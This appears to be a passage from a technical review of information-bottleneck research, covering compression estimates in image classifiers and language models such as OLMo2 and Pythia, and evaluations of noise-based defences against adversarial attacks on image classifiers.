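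The strongest negative correlation came from the 1024–20–20–20–10 network on MNIST, where stronger weight decay increased I(X;T) while accuracy fell. Nothnagel and Geiger find this surprising and do not explain it. This network was also moving into underfitting, so underfitting does not always lower I(X;T). Even the correlations that agree with the compression theory may therefore reflect a penalty that was too strong rather than a benefit from discarding detail.

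A more direct test would correlate accuracy with the surplus I(X;T|Y), which appears in Kawaguchi and colleagues' generalisation bound. Nothnagel and Geiger estimated both I(X;T) and I(T;Y), so they could have calculated this surplus, but they report correlations only for I(X;T). They also use only validation accuracy. The gap between training and validation accuracy would help to distinguish networks that overfit from those that never learned the task.

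The study's networks are also small, and only their narrowest layers give reliable estimates. The compression score is positive whenever a layer's information ends below its highest value, even if it was rising at the end of training. Weight decay or width changed along with the information, so the correlations cannot show the effect of changing the information alone. Alemi and colleagues came closer to testing this when they varied β. Nothnagel and Geiger accept that better estimators could handle slightly wider layers, but they do not expect existing ones to work for contemporary networks on common datasets.

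### Networks that discard nothing until the last step

If generalisation required hidden layers to lose information, a network that could not lose any should generalise badly. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built such a network for ImageNet. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = b, b′ = a + F(b),

where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions and ReLUs. F itself can lose information, because the block also passes on b unchanged. To undo the block, one reads b from a′, computes F(b) again, and subtracts it from b′ to get a. For example, if a = 3, b = 2 and F(b) = b², the outputs are 2 and 7, and 7 − 2² gives back 3.

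Image classifiers usually shrink the image as it passes through, for instance by keeping only the largest of several neighbouring values. Jacobsen and colleagues instead rearranged the values, turning each 2 × 2 square of positions into four channels at a single position. Their network discards information only after the last block, when it averages over positions, applies a ReLU and computes the 1,000 class scores.

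They compared two versions against a standard residual network (ResNet) and RevNet, an earlier design whose blocks are reversible but which loses information when it shrinks the image.

| Network | Error on ImageNet | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, larger version | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, smaller version | 26.7% | 29 million |

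The larger version matches the ResNet but needs about seven times as many parameters. The smaller version has a similar number of parameters to the ResNet, but its error is 2 percentage points higher. Jacobsen and colleagues think that more tuning could narrow the gap. Keeping all the information about the input may require more parameters or increase error, but it does not prevent good generalisation on a large and difficult dataset.

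They also ran the smaller network backwards. The reconstructed validation images differed from the originals by about three parts in a million, which is close to the computer's rounding error. This result is stronger than the mathematical fact that a tanh layer can be one-to-one, because it shows that the information survives in the numbers the computer stores.

The experiment refutes Tishby and Zaslavsky's claim that compression is necessary for generalisation, if compression means a loss of mutual information in the hidden layers. In every block of the i-RevNet, I(X;T) equals the full entropy of the input, before and after training. The i-RevNet is also less exceptional than it may seem, since Geiger found that the convolutional layers in the studies he reviewed appear to act as one-to-one functions on the dataset throughout training. He concluded that a good representation need not be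 minimal.

The i-RevNet shows that a network can leave compression until the last step, where its output is a choice among 1,000 classes and so carries at most 10 bits. This does not refute the claim that compression can help, or that ordinary networks often compress.

The clustering view is also compatible with the i-RevNet results, which give it some support. Jacobsen and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on the network's representations of 100 ImageNet classes at each depth. One separated the classes with flat boundaries, and the other gave each image the label of the nearest training image. Both became more accurate with depth, especially over the last three layers, and accuracy rose similarly in a standard ResNet. In the final representation, the 200 or so directions of greatest variation were enough for nearly full accuracy. The i-RevNet had therefore brought images of the same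 class closer together, relative to images of other classes, without giving any two images the same representation.

Such a network loses no information when its activations are exact, but it can compress heavily once they are noisy. Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly the final representation of a typical image responds to small changes in each of the 150,528 independent directions of the input. The 1,000 most sensitive directions accounted for 80% of the total squared response, and the 10,000 most sensitive for 97%. By these figures, the typical response in the remaining 140,000 directions is about 60 times weaker than in the top 1,000, so noise small enough to leave the top directions readable could hide most of the others.

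## Do large networks and language models compress?

Counting activation patterns is infeasible in a layer with hundreds of neurons, so studies of large networks use substitutes for the exact I(X;T). Some compare pairs of representations, some try to reconstruct a layer's input, and some examine the directions of the representation vectors. A layer can compress by one of these measures but not by another.

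### Kernel estimates in VGG16

Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Tensor Kernels and Matrix-Based Entropy*, studied VGG16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights. Their estimator compares a layer's activations for every pair of images in a batch. For images i and j, whose representations lie a distance d_ij apart, it computes

k_ij = exp(−d_ij²/s²),

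which is 1 for identical representations and close to zero for representations much further apart than the width s. Dividing this matrix by the number of images gives eigenvalues λ that sum to 1, and the estimated entropy is −Σ λ log₂ λ. Multiplying the matrices for the input and the layer entry by entry, and rescaling, gives a joint entropy in the same way. The estimate of I(X;T) is the sum of the two separate entropies minus the joint one.

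With two images, the layer's entropy is 1 bit if the representations are many widths apart, 0.90 bits at one width, 0.50 bits at half a width, and zero if they coincide. The width s therefore matters as much as the bin width does in binning. For each layer, Wickstrøm and colleagues chose the width that made images of the same class look most alike and images of different classes least alike. They searched between 0.1 and 10 times the mean distance between representations in the batch, so shrinking a whole layer does not lower the estimate. But once the classes separate, this width tends to blur the differences within them, so the estimate comes close to measuring clustering by class.

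The estimator was validated on 100-dimensional Gaussian data with known entropy and mutual information. Its estimates had a correlation of about 0.99 with the exact values but did not equal them, so they are a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size in bits. The width in this test came from the median distance between samples, so the test does not check the rule that uses labels.

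Wickstrøm and colleagues found both a fitting and a compression phase in a ReLU network trained on MNIST and modelled on one used by Saxe and colleagues, who had found no compression in its hidden layers. The two studies used different estimators, and Wickstrøm and colleagues also added batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations over a batch.

They then trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 twice and averaged the results. Several layers showed both the fitting and compression phases on the training images. On the test images, the fitting phase was still clear, but only the output layer compressed. Accuracy was about 100% on the training images and 90% on the test images. If compression explained why the network does well on new images, we would expect to see it there too. The difference fits the clustering view better, since neural collapse also describes what happens to training images.

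Stopping training when validation accuracy no longer improves, a common way to prevent overfitting, would have ended the MNIST network's training before several layers compressed. A 2019 version of the study, *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy*, therefore suggested that compression may be linked to overfitting. By 2023, the study included the caveat that very large networks sometimes improve again if training continues after they start to overfit.

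The estimates satisfied the data processing inequality in every layer of the MNIST network and all but one layer of VGG16. This improves on an earlier kernel method, which violated the inequality when *Convergence Behavior of DNNs with Mutual-Information-Based Regularization* (Jónsson, Cherubini and Eleftheriou, 2020) applied it to the same architecture. However, each estimate came from a batch of 100 images, so no estimated entropy could exceed log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits.

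### Trained layers and random layers

A fall in information from layer to layer need not come from training, because a narrow layer loses information whatever its weights. Spiridonov and colleagues separated the effects of training and layer width by comparing trained layers with random ones. They used nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet, plus versions of two of them trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for 13 models in all.

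A convolutional layer applies its filters to one small patch of its input at a time. For each layer, a linear decoder was fitted to reconstruct these patches from the layer's output, using one patch from each of 40,000 images, and tested on patches from 8,000 other images. Recoverability is the fraction of the patches' variance that the decoder reconstructs. Because the patches come from the layer's own input rather than the original image, recoverability measures what that layer loses, not losses from earlier layers.

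In seven of the nine ImageNet networks, the input to the first layer whose filters cover more than one position was almost fully recoverable, but recoverability at the last such layer was only 0.1 to 0.4. The number of directions that hold 98% of the variance in a layer's input, divided by the number of output channels, predicted recoverability better than depth did. For example, four layers of a 50-layer ResNet have identical dimensions, but their ratios are 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and their recoverability is 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The second layer, whose input has the fewest such directions, loses the least information.

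Spiridonov and colleagues then replaced each layer's weights with random ones and fed the layer the same patches. On average, the trained weights preserved less than the random weights in 10 of the 13 models. The average differences (trained minus random) were small, from −0.103 in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to +0.039 in an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Three of the ten negative differences were smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, which Spiridonov and colleagues regard as small enough to depend on the choice of decoder. Most of the loss in these networks therefore comes from their architecture and the structure of their inputs, and training changes it only slightly.

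A small average change can result from larger effects that cancel. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts along different directions. Spiridonov and colleagues copied the trained directions into random layers and, separately, the trained amounts of stretching. Copying the directions raised recoverability in 11 of 13 models, but copying the amounts lowered it in all 13, as did matching how often each trained neuron is active. In the 50-layer ResNet, these three interventions changed recoverability by +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, respectively, while the full effect of training was −0.003.

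The answer also depends on whether one measures variance or information. For four layers of an 18-layer ResNet, Spiridonov and colleagues modelled the patches as Gaussian and the layers as linear with added noise, so they could calculate the mutual information exactly. In three of the layers, the trained filters carried less information than random filters at every noise level. In one of these three, at the lowest noise level, the trained filters carried 206 bits and the random filters 261. In the other two of these three layers, however, the trained filters had higher recoverability when the noise was low. Recoverability, the variance-based measure, gives most weight to the directions in which the input varies most, whereas mutual information counts every direction that stands out from the noise.

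### Soft entropy

A language model is trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. X is then the preceding text and Y the text that follows. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, argue that this training is a form of lossy compression and that it approaches the optimal curve of the information bottleneck. Ordinary binning needs too much memory at this scale, so they used a smoother version called soft entropy:

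1. Run the text through the model, take the representation of every token in a layer, and rescale it to length 1, so that only its direction remains.
2. Draw 100 reference points at random from the sphere of vectors of length 1.
3. Calculate the cosine between the representation and each reference point, divide by a temperature ε, and apply a softmax, which turns the results into 100 positive weights that sum to 1. The nearest points get the largest weights.
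4. Average the weights over all tokens and take the entropy of the result. Divide by log 100, so that the maximum is 1, and average over layers.
5. Repeat this for each group of tokens with the same label, such as all occurrences of "the". Average these entropies according to how common each label is and subtract the average from the overall entropy.

The result estimates I(X;T) if the labels come from the input and I(T;Y) if they come from the text that follows. The temperature is approximately 1/√(2d ln 100), where d is the number of dimensions, or about 0.0046 for the largest model (d = 5,120). The cosine with a random point typically differs from zero by about 0.014, and a reference point whose cosine is higher than another's by that amount gets about 20 times the weight.

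Suppose the layer output one of the 100 reference points, chosen at random with those weights, instead of its representation. The estimate is exactly the mutual information between the label and that point. It is therefore well defined, but it describes a much noisier network than the real language model, which is deterministic. The chosen point carries at most 6.6 bits, however much information the representation holds. At the end of training, the highest value for information about the current token in any of the models was 0.15, or about 1 bit.

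Using only directions avoids the rescaling problem, because multiplying a layer's activations by a constant doesn't change their directions. The choice of reference points is cruder, because the cosines depend only on the part of a representation that lies along those points' 100 directions, out of thousands. Random directions usually preserve the broad pattern of distances but can miss fine differences that the model uses.

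### OLMo2 over pre-training

Conklin and colleagues applied the method to OLMo2, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from general text. They measured each checkpoint on 10,000 samples from C4, a broad crawl of the internet, using up to 512 tokens of each sample.

The 7-billion-parameter model first gained information about the following text. I(X;T) then fell slowly for most of training, starting at about the time the prediction loss began to level off. During this decline, I(T;Y) held steady when X was the current token and Y the next token, but it also fell when the contexts were three or four tokens on each side. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase of gaining information, but then oscillated and drifted away from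 the line that Conklin and colleagues use as the bound.

Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress. Results from SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, support this, since it also expanded and compressed without approaching the line. Results from Pythia, another family with public checkpoints, don't fit the conclusion, because the 1.4-billion-parameter model expanded and then compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model is undertrained, since Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. This is plausible, but if so, compression depends on the amount of training relative to size, and results from three OLMo2 models cannot establish a threshold at 7 billion parameters.

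The two phases are fairly robust for the 7-billion-parameter model. Both phases still appeared when Conklin and colleagues used 50 reference points instead of 100, and when they replaced C4 with instruction data or exam questions.

### The line used as the bound

The claim that the compression is nearly optimal is much weaker. Conklin and colleagues could not compute the optimal curve for the full problem, so they used the line I(X;T) = I(T;Y) instead and defined optimality as the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T). They acknowledge that this line is generally looser than the true curve. The two coincide in the eight-pattern example because the pattern fully determines the label. A token only partly determines the next one, so the true curve generally lies below the line, and a model's distance from the line does not measure its distance from the optimum.

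The shortened contexts cause a more serious problem, because with them the line is not strictly a bound. The data processing inequality guarantees that I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;T) only when X is everything that T depends on. Here T depends on up to 512 tokens, while X contains only one to four. Suppose X is the current token, and the next token depends only on the previous token and is unrelated to the current one. A representation that keeps just the previous token then has information about the next token but none about the current one, which puts it above the line.

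Rare contexts can also push the ratio towards 1. If every four-token context occurred only once in the sample, each group in step 5 would contain a single token. The average entropy within groups would then be the same for labels from the text before and after, so the two information estimates would be equal and the ratio exactly 1, whatever the model had learned. Real samples contain repeated contexts, and Conklin and colleagues found that estimates for up to three tokens changed little after 5,000 samples. But they also found that models lie closer to the line as contexts get longer. Sparse data would produce the same trend, though they think it probably arises because the training objective pushes models to represent each token in its context. They note that noise in their four-token estimates puts some models on the wrong side of the line.

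The remaining evidence for compression is a change in geometry. As OLMo2 7B trains, the directions of its representations first become more distinctive for each token and later less so. By the same measure, they do not lose information about the next token. This is a version of the two-phase pattern in a network of practical size, and it resembles the earlier binned results more than a fall in exact mutual information.

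### Correlations across 47 models

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families. They correlated each model's information estimates with its average score on six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. These are the rank correlations, with the first three calculated for single tokens:

| Quantity | Correlation with average score |
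|---|---|
| I(X;T) | −0.38 |
| I(T;Y) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| I(T;Y)/I(X;T) | 0.52 |
| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

The ratio of 0.52 is the most direct evidence here for the bottleneck account. Models that keep less information about the current token, relative to the next, tend to score better on the benchmarks, even though the information estimates come from general web text. However, better models also devote a larger share of their information to the preceding two to four tokens. They keep less about the current token on its own and more about its context, which is as much a change in what they represent as a reduction.

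To measure preference information, Conklin and colleagues applied soft entropy to 10,000 samples from a dataset in which each prompt has one preferred and one rejected response, using "preferred" and "rejected" as the labels. This quantity has the strongest correlation, but it measures how differently a model represents good and bad answers, not how much it compresses. They note that the preferred responses in this dataset are often more correct or more relevant, so part of the correlation may arise because models that can recognise a right answer also do better on tests. Preference information also predicted instruction-following scores (0.39), which the ratio did not (0.07).

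Neither correlation can show that compressing a model's representations would improve it. Better training data could both raise the scores and change the representations. Conklin and colleagues controlled for the number of parameters in additional correlations, but not for the data or the training method. Models from one family also share data and methods, so 47 models provide fewer than 47 independent comparisons. The scores don't measure overfitting either. Language models often see each text only once, so there is little of the gap between performance on training data and on new data that compression was supposed to explain. A stronger test would be to train several copies of one model on the same data, changing only a penalty on I(X;T).

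### Entropy from layer to layer

Soft entropy gives one value for a whole model. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each layer separately. It takes the representations of all tokens in one prompt, calculates the dot product of every pair, and applies the same eigenvalue formula as the kernel method. The result, called prompt entropy, is high when the tokens spread evenly over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. Prompt entropy does not compare the representations with X or Y, so it does not estimate I(X;T).

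In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, prompt entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the output. The dip deepened during training and was deeper in larger Pythia models, up to 1 billion parameters. BERT, which reads text in both directions, kept high entropy throughout. Among five image models, the one that predicts an image patch by patch showed the same dip. Skean and colleagues therefore attribute the dip to training a model to predict the next element of a sequence. Their results for Mamba complicate this explanation, because Mamba also predicts the next token but had a much flatter entropy curve. Its architecture differs from Pythia's.

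They link the dip in entropy to better representations. On 32 tasks that use a layer's representations, such as classification and clustering, some intermediate layer nearly always beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. But the main correlation they report between entropy and task scores is an unsigned measure from 0 to 1, so it cannot show whether low or high entropy goes with better scores. A version of the language model Qwen 2.5 with further training in mathematics and step-by-step reasoning had higher prompt entropy than the original.

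*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) attributes most of the dip to extremely large activations on the token that marks the beginning of the text. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose representations are equally long and at right angles to each other, which gives an entropy of 6.6 bits. Making one of them 100 times longer lowers the entropy to about 0.14 bits, although the other 99 are as easy to tell apart as before. This explanation also fits the results of Skean and colleagues, who saw the sharp drop only after the steps that add a layer's output to its input, where a very large value can carry over from layer to layer.

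The two approaches to language models therefore agree less than their shared terms suggest. Soft entropy rescales every token's vector to length 1, so a single huge activation cannot produce the compression in OLMo2, while prompt entropy is highly sensitive to such activations. They also give different impressions of how model size affects compression. The dip in prompt entropy deepened as Pythia grew to 1 billion parameters, but when measured by soft entropy, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model compressed and the 6.9-billion-parameter one did not.

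*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same fall and rise in entropy across layers, but the most compressed layers did not have the best representations. The paper tests how far representations reflect meaning rather than shared words. Representations separated cleanly by meaning only in later layers, after entropy had started to rise again.

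## Does noise in activations make a network robust?

On both the bottleneck view and the smoothing view, noise should make a network more robust. A layer that discards irrelevant detail leaves an attacker less to exploit, and a smoother function responds less to small changes in its input. How much noise helps depends on the kind of change. Random corruption, such as static, alters each pixel without regard to the network. Natural shifts, such as blur, rotation or snow, alter many pixels in a coordinated way. An attacker chooses an adversarial change because it causes an error.

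### Random changes and chosen ones

Suppose a network's score is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels in a 28 × 28 image, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. If each pixel randomly goes up or down by 0.1, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that all the effects add up, which moves the score by 0.1 × 784 = 78.4. The attacker can therefore move the score by 2.8 by changing each pixel by less than 0.004. A network can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail when an attacker makes much smaller changes.

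The simplest attack on a real network is the fast gradient sign method. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient each time and keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. Researchers often restart it from several random points near the image and count the network as wrong if any attempt succeeds. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a common limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031.

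### The variational bottleneck under attack

Early evidence suggested that the bottleneck makes networks more robust. Alemi and colleagues attacked their networks on MNIST with a method that searches for a small change to the image, measured by Euclidean distance, that causes an error. The attack reduced the accuracy of deterministic networks to 0%, whether or not they were trained with dropout. The variational networks did significantly better over a broad range of β, although they had not been trained on adversarial images.

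On ImageNet, they took 30 images that the variational network classified correctly and tried to make it label each one "soccer ball". The attack failed to produce that label for 13 images, whereas it always succeeded against the comparable deterministic network. It also had to make changes to the images that were nearly seven times as large on average. But the attack still changed the variational network's answer on all 30 images, so its accuracy under attack, the usual measure of robustness, was zero on them.

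Two results from the MNIST experiments make it doubtful that limiting information caused the resistance. Resistance was surprisingly high even with β close to zero, where training had removed most of the noise and the penalty on information had almost no effect. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to the form of their classifier, which is approximately quadratic. Switching the noise off at test also made no noticeable difference, so any protection must have come from the trained weights rather than the noise itself.

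Alemi later co-wrote a re-examination of these claims, *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021). The team trained variational networks on MNIST with much the same design and again found large gains over a deterministic network under the fast gradient sign method. At ε = 0.5, however, an attacker can turn every pixel mid-grey, which makes all images identical, so no classifier can do better than guessing one digit in ten. The variational networks scored above 10%, which meant that the attack was failing to find changes that must exist.

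Korshunova and colleagues confirmed the suspicion using PGD with 40 steps and ε = 0.2. As they increased the number of restarts, the accuracy of the variational networks fell to zero.

They also trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck. A standard PGD attack with one restart gave an odd result here too, with some undefended deterministic networks beating the 45.8% accuracy that earlier work had reported for a network trained to resist attacks. A stronger combination of attacks, at ε = 8/255, reduced the deterministic networks' accuracy to 0%. The bottleneck networks' accuracy varied greatly with the random seed, and the best one kept 15.8%. Without an attack, these networks were right more than 90% of the time.

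Korshunova and colleagues call their evidence inconclusive on whether bottlenecks improve on an undefended network. Some of the CIFAR-10 networks were significantly better than the baseline, but nobody knows how to obtain them reliably. The loss around an image was nearly flat in many directions, so its gradient gave the attack little information, but a harmful change could still exist nearby.

Korshunova and colleagues give a small example of how a bottleneck can miss the robust solution. The label is 1 or −1, and the first of two features always has the same sign as the label, with a size anywhere from 0 to 10. The second has the right sign 90% of the time and a size of at most 1. A classifier needs only one bit, the sign of the first feature. If it used only that bit, an attacker who could change each feature by 1 would cause errors on 10% of inputs. The variational classifier also relied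 on the second feature, which the attacker could exploit by shifting that feature by 1. Korshunova and colleagues are unsure why training did not find the better solution. In any case, the bottleneck objective has no term for how far an input lies from the decision boundary, an objection Amjad and Geiger had already raised on theoretical grounds.

### Averaging over the noise

A flat loss is one form of gradient masking, in which a network resists an attack because its gradients are useless to the attacker. Noise at inference can produce another form. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that each run of a noisy network gives a different gradient. An attacker who uses only one run fits the altered image to that run's noise, but the network classifies the image with fresh noise.

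An attacker can overcome the noise by averaging the gradient over many draws. Suppose the loss rises with a certain pixel at an average rate of 1, with a standard deviation of 5 across runs. A single run gives the attacker the right direction for that pixel 58% of the time. Averaging over 25 runs raises this to 84%, and averaging over 100 raises it to 98%. The attacker needs to know only the distribution of the noise, not the values the network will draw.

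Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted by a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. They judged that seven relied on spoiled gradients, and defeated six of these completely and one partially. One of the six, stochastic activation pruning, resembles dropout applied at inference. In each layer, it randomly sets activations to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws, took many steps, and fixed a numerical problem in the gradient calculation. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031.

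A noisy network can label the same image differently from one try to the next, so Athalye and colleagues also counted an image as correct if any of ten tries gave the right label. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 was still below 10%.

Adversarial training, which needs no noise, withstood their attacks. It generates attacks on the current network throughout training and teaches the network to classify the altered images correctly. A network trained this way kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Adversarial training is therefore the natural baseline for noise defences, and a defence that combines the two needs evidence that the noise adds robustness.

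### Noise levels that training can adjust

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, tested such a combination. They replaced each value v in a layer with

v + αη,

where η is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's own values and α is a number that training adjusts. Each layer has one α. Multiplying all the values in a layer by a constant also multiplies the noise, so training cannot escape this noise by rescaling, but it can reduce α. By default the noise goes on the weights, and other versions put it on the activations or the input.

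With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the noise almost disappeared. Every α fell from 0.25 to below 0.01, and the network had 92% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD at ε = 8/255. Training also tends to remove the noise in the variational bottleneck when β is zero, since in both cases no term in the loss favors noise.

Adversarial training rewarded the noise, because noise made the attacks used in training less effective. But only the first five of the network's 20 layers kept an α above 0.04. The noise also had to be on while the training attacks were generated. When it was off, one α grew out of control and accuracy under PGD was only 18%.

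These are the results for a 20-layer residual network under PGD with seven steps. Every network in the table had adversarial training.

| Noise during training | Clean accuracy, as trained | Under PGD, noise on | Under PGD, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | not applicable | 39.1% |
| On weights | 84.9% | 45.9% | 31.5% |
| On layer outputs | 85.2% | 43.8% | 33.9% |
| On network input | 85.1% | 43.3% | 34.9% |

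Adversarial training alone raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 39.1%, and noise on the layer outputs added 4.7 points. Adversarial training therefore provided most of the combined method's protection, even if the figures are accurate.

The last column is evidence that noise did not teach the networks a smoother or more robust function. If it had, some of the benefit should have remained with the noise switched off, but the networks trained with noise then did worse than the one trained without it. This pattern was weaker in larger networks, and a 56-layer network trained with noise did slightly better with its noise off than one trained without noise (41.6% to 40.1%).

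Rakin and colleagues concluded that the gain did not come mainly from the noise spoiling the gradients. Their defence showed none of five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had listed, such as a one-step attack working better than one with many steps. It still beat adversarial training alone when they increased the number of PGD steps to 100. Another attack, which estimates gradients from the network's output scores instead of calculating them, succeeded on 58% of 200 images with noise on the weights and 70% with noise on the layer outputs, compared with nearly 80% for adversarial training alone. But noise in the scores also disturbs that attack's estimates, so this comparison does not avoid the problem of spoiled gradients.

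In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) ran the missing test on ImageNet. They applied the method to a 50-layer residual network with 100 of the classes and to a vision transformer with all 1,000. They averaged the gradients over 25 noise draws for the residual network and 5 for the transformer. Both networks had adversarial training, and the attack was PGD with ten steps and five restarts. The table gives the results at ε = 4/255 with one α per layer.

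| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, one draw per step | PGD, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, no noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | not needed |
| Noise on weights | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| Noise on layer outputs | 82.1% | 55.1% | 42.6% |
| Vision transformer, no noise | 65.0% | 27.2% | not needed |
| Noise on weights | 68.8% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

When the attack used one noise draw per step, noise appeared to add between 4 and 10 points. Every noisy network was less robust than the same network without noise when the attack averaged gradients over several draws. This reversal occurred in all 16 combinations tested, including attacks at ε = 2/255 and versions with a separate α for each channel or each value. Some noisy networks still had an advantage under an averaged one-step attack, but lost it under a ten-step one.

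Popovic and colleagues did not retest the CIFAR-10 networks, so they did not directly refute the original figures. Their result does show that a noise defence can pass the five-item checklist even when its apparent gain comes from masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues had acknowledged that the list might not cover every case.

Noise may have done harm by weakening the adversarial training. The noisy networks were more accurate on clean images and less accurate under the stronger attack, as one would expect from weaker adversarial training. If noise makes the attacks used in training less effective, the network learns to resist attacks that are easier than those it will face. Neither study tested this explanation, but one could do so by averaging the gradients during training too.

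Noise can also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that a small increase in the noise, to σ = 0.02, reduced a network to random guessing when the noise was present at test but not in training.

 

Accuracy on clean images recovered when the network was trained with the noise. According to *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, raising σ further to 0.07 improved robustness but lowered this accuracy, and high robustness required noise in every layer.

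Adversarial training is the only method tested here that keeps a clear advantage under a fair attack. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem because its certificate covers every change within the radius, whether or not an attacker can find it.

### Noise shaped like real changes

Most of these defences add noise independently to each value, but in the brain the random variation of different neurons is correlated. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether such correlations could help artificial networks.

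In 2020 Joel Dapello and others combined fixed visual features, modelled on the primary visual cortex, with randomly varying neural responses, and found that the combination made image classifiers more robust. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation based on how noise interacts with the geometry of the representations. The 2020 design changed the features as well as adding noise, so its overall robustness does not measure the contribution of noise alone.

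Preble and colleagues derive the shape of the noise from the changes a network should learn to ignore:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Run each training image through it twice, once clean and once modified, for instance by blurring. Record how the activations of one layer differ.
3. Calculate the covariance of these differences, which describes how much each activation changes and which activations change together.
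4. Add Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer, freeze the weights up to that point, and retrain the later layers on clean images.

They compared this "full" noise with two simpler kinds. Diagonal noise gives each activation its own variance but no correlations, and identity noise gives every activation the same variance. They scaled all three to the same average variance per activation.

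Correlated noise can make a network robust to changes that independent noise doesn't prepare it for. Suppose a network has two activations, where the first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is 0 for both. Suppose also that brightening or darkening an image shifts both activations by the same amount. With independent noise, the second activation is useless, so the later layers learn to use only the sign of the first. A shift of −3 then turns 1 into −2 and causes an error. If the noise always adds the same amount to both activations, the later layers can cancel it by subtracting the second from the first. This subtraction also cancels the brightness shift, since (−2) − (−3) = 1, and the answer stays right.

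The main experiments used a small convolutional network with tanh activations on Fashion-MNIST, with noise in the second convolutional layer. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs. The attacks have ε = 0.16, and the other modifications are fairly strong. In each row, the shape of the full and diagonal noise comes from the same modification used in the test.

| Modification | Full | Diagonal | Identity | No noise |
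|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 82% | 70% | 62% | 59% |
| Impulse noise | 82% | 72% | 69% | 57% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Brightness | 84% | 61% | 44% | 57% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| PGD attack | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| AutoPGD attack (a stronger variant) | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |

Among random corruptions, identity noise clearly helped against impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, but its gain against Gaussian noise was within measurement uncertainty. It did almost nothing for natural shifts, and it made the network worse at handling changes in brightness. Full noise more than doubled accuracy under motion blur and rotation but did not help with elastic distortion.

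Masked gradients cannot explain the gains against blur or rotation, because no attacker is searching for a weakness. These gains are the most convincing evidence here that noise in activations can improve robustness. But the method needs matched clean and modified images, and anyone who has those could train on the modified images directly. Preble and colleagues do not report how the two approaches compare on natural shifts, so it is unclear whether noise is a better way to use the same data.

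The gains against attacks are less certain. Preble and colleagues do not mention averaging the gradients over the noise, and without this step the figures for PGD and AutoPGD may be too high. They also tested an attack that tries random changes to square patches of the image instead of using gradients. Under this attack, accuracy was 75% with full noise, 59% with identity noise and 6% with none. As with the attack based on output scores, noise may disrupt the search by making a harmful change look harmless on one try.

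Even on these figures, adversarial training did better. Against PGD at ε = 0.1, it reached 74% when adversarial examples made up 80% of the training data, compared with 57% for full noise. Adding Gaussian noise only to the images also generally protected better than full noise against weak and moderate attacks. Full noise did better only against strong attacks, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

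### From one modification to another

In practice, nobody knows in advance exactly how an input will change, so it matters whether noise shaped by one modification also protects against others. Noise shaped by a natural shift, such as motion blur or rotation, helped with that shift but usually did little or no better than no noise on other natural shifts. The exceptions were two pairs with similar effects: Gaussian and impulse noise, and brightness and snow.

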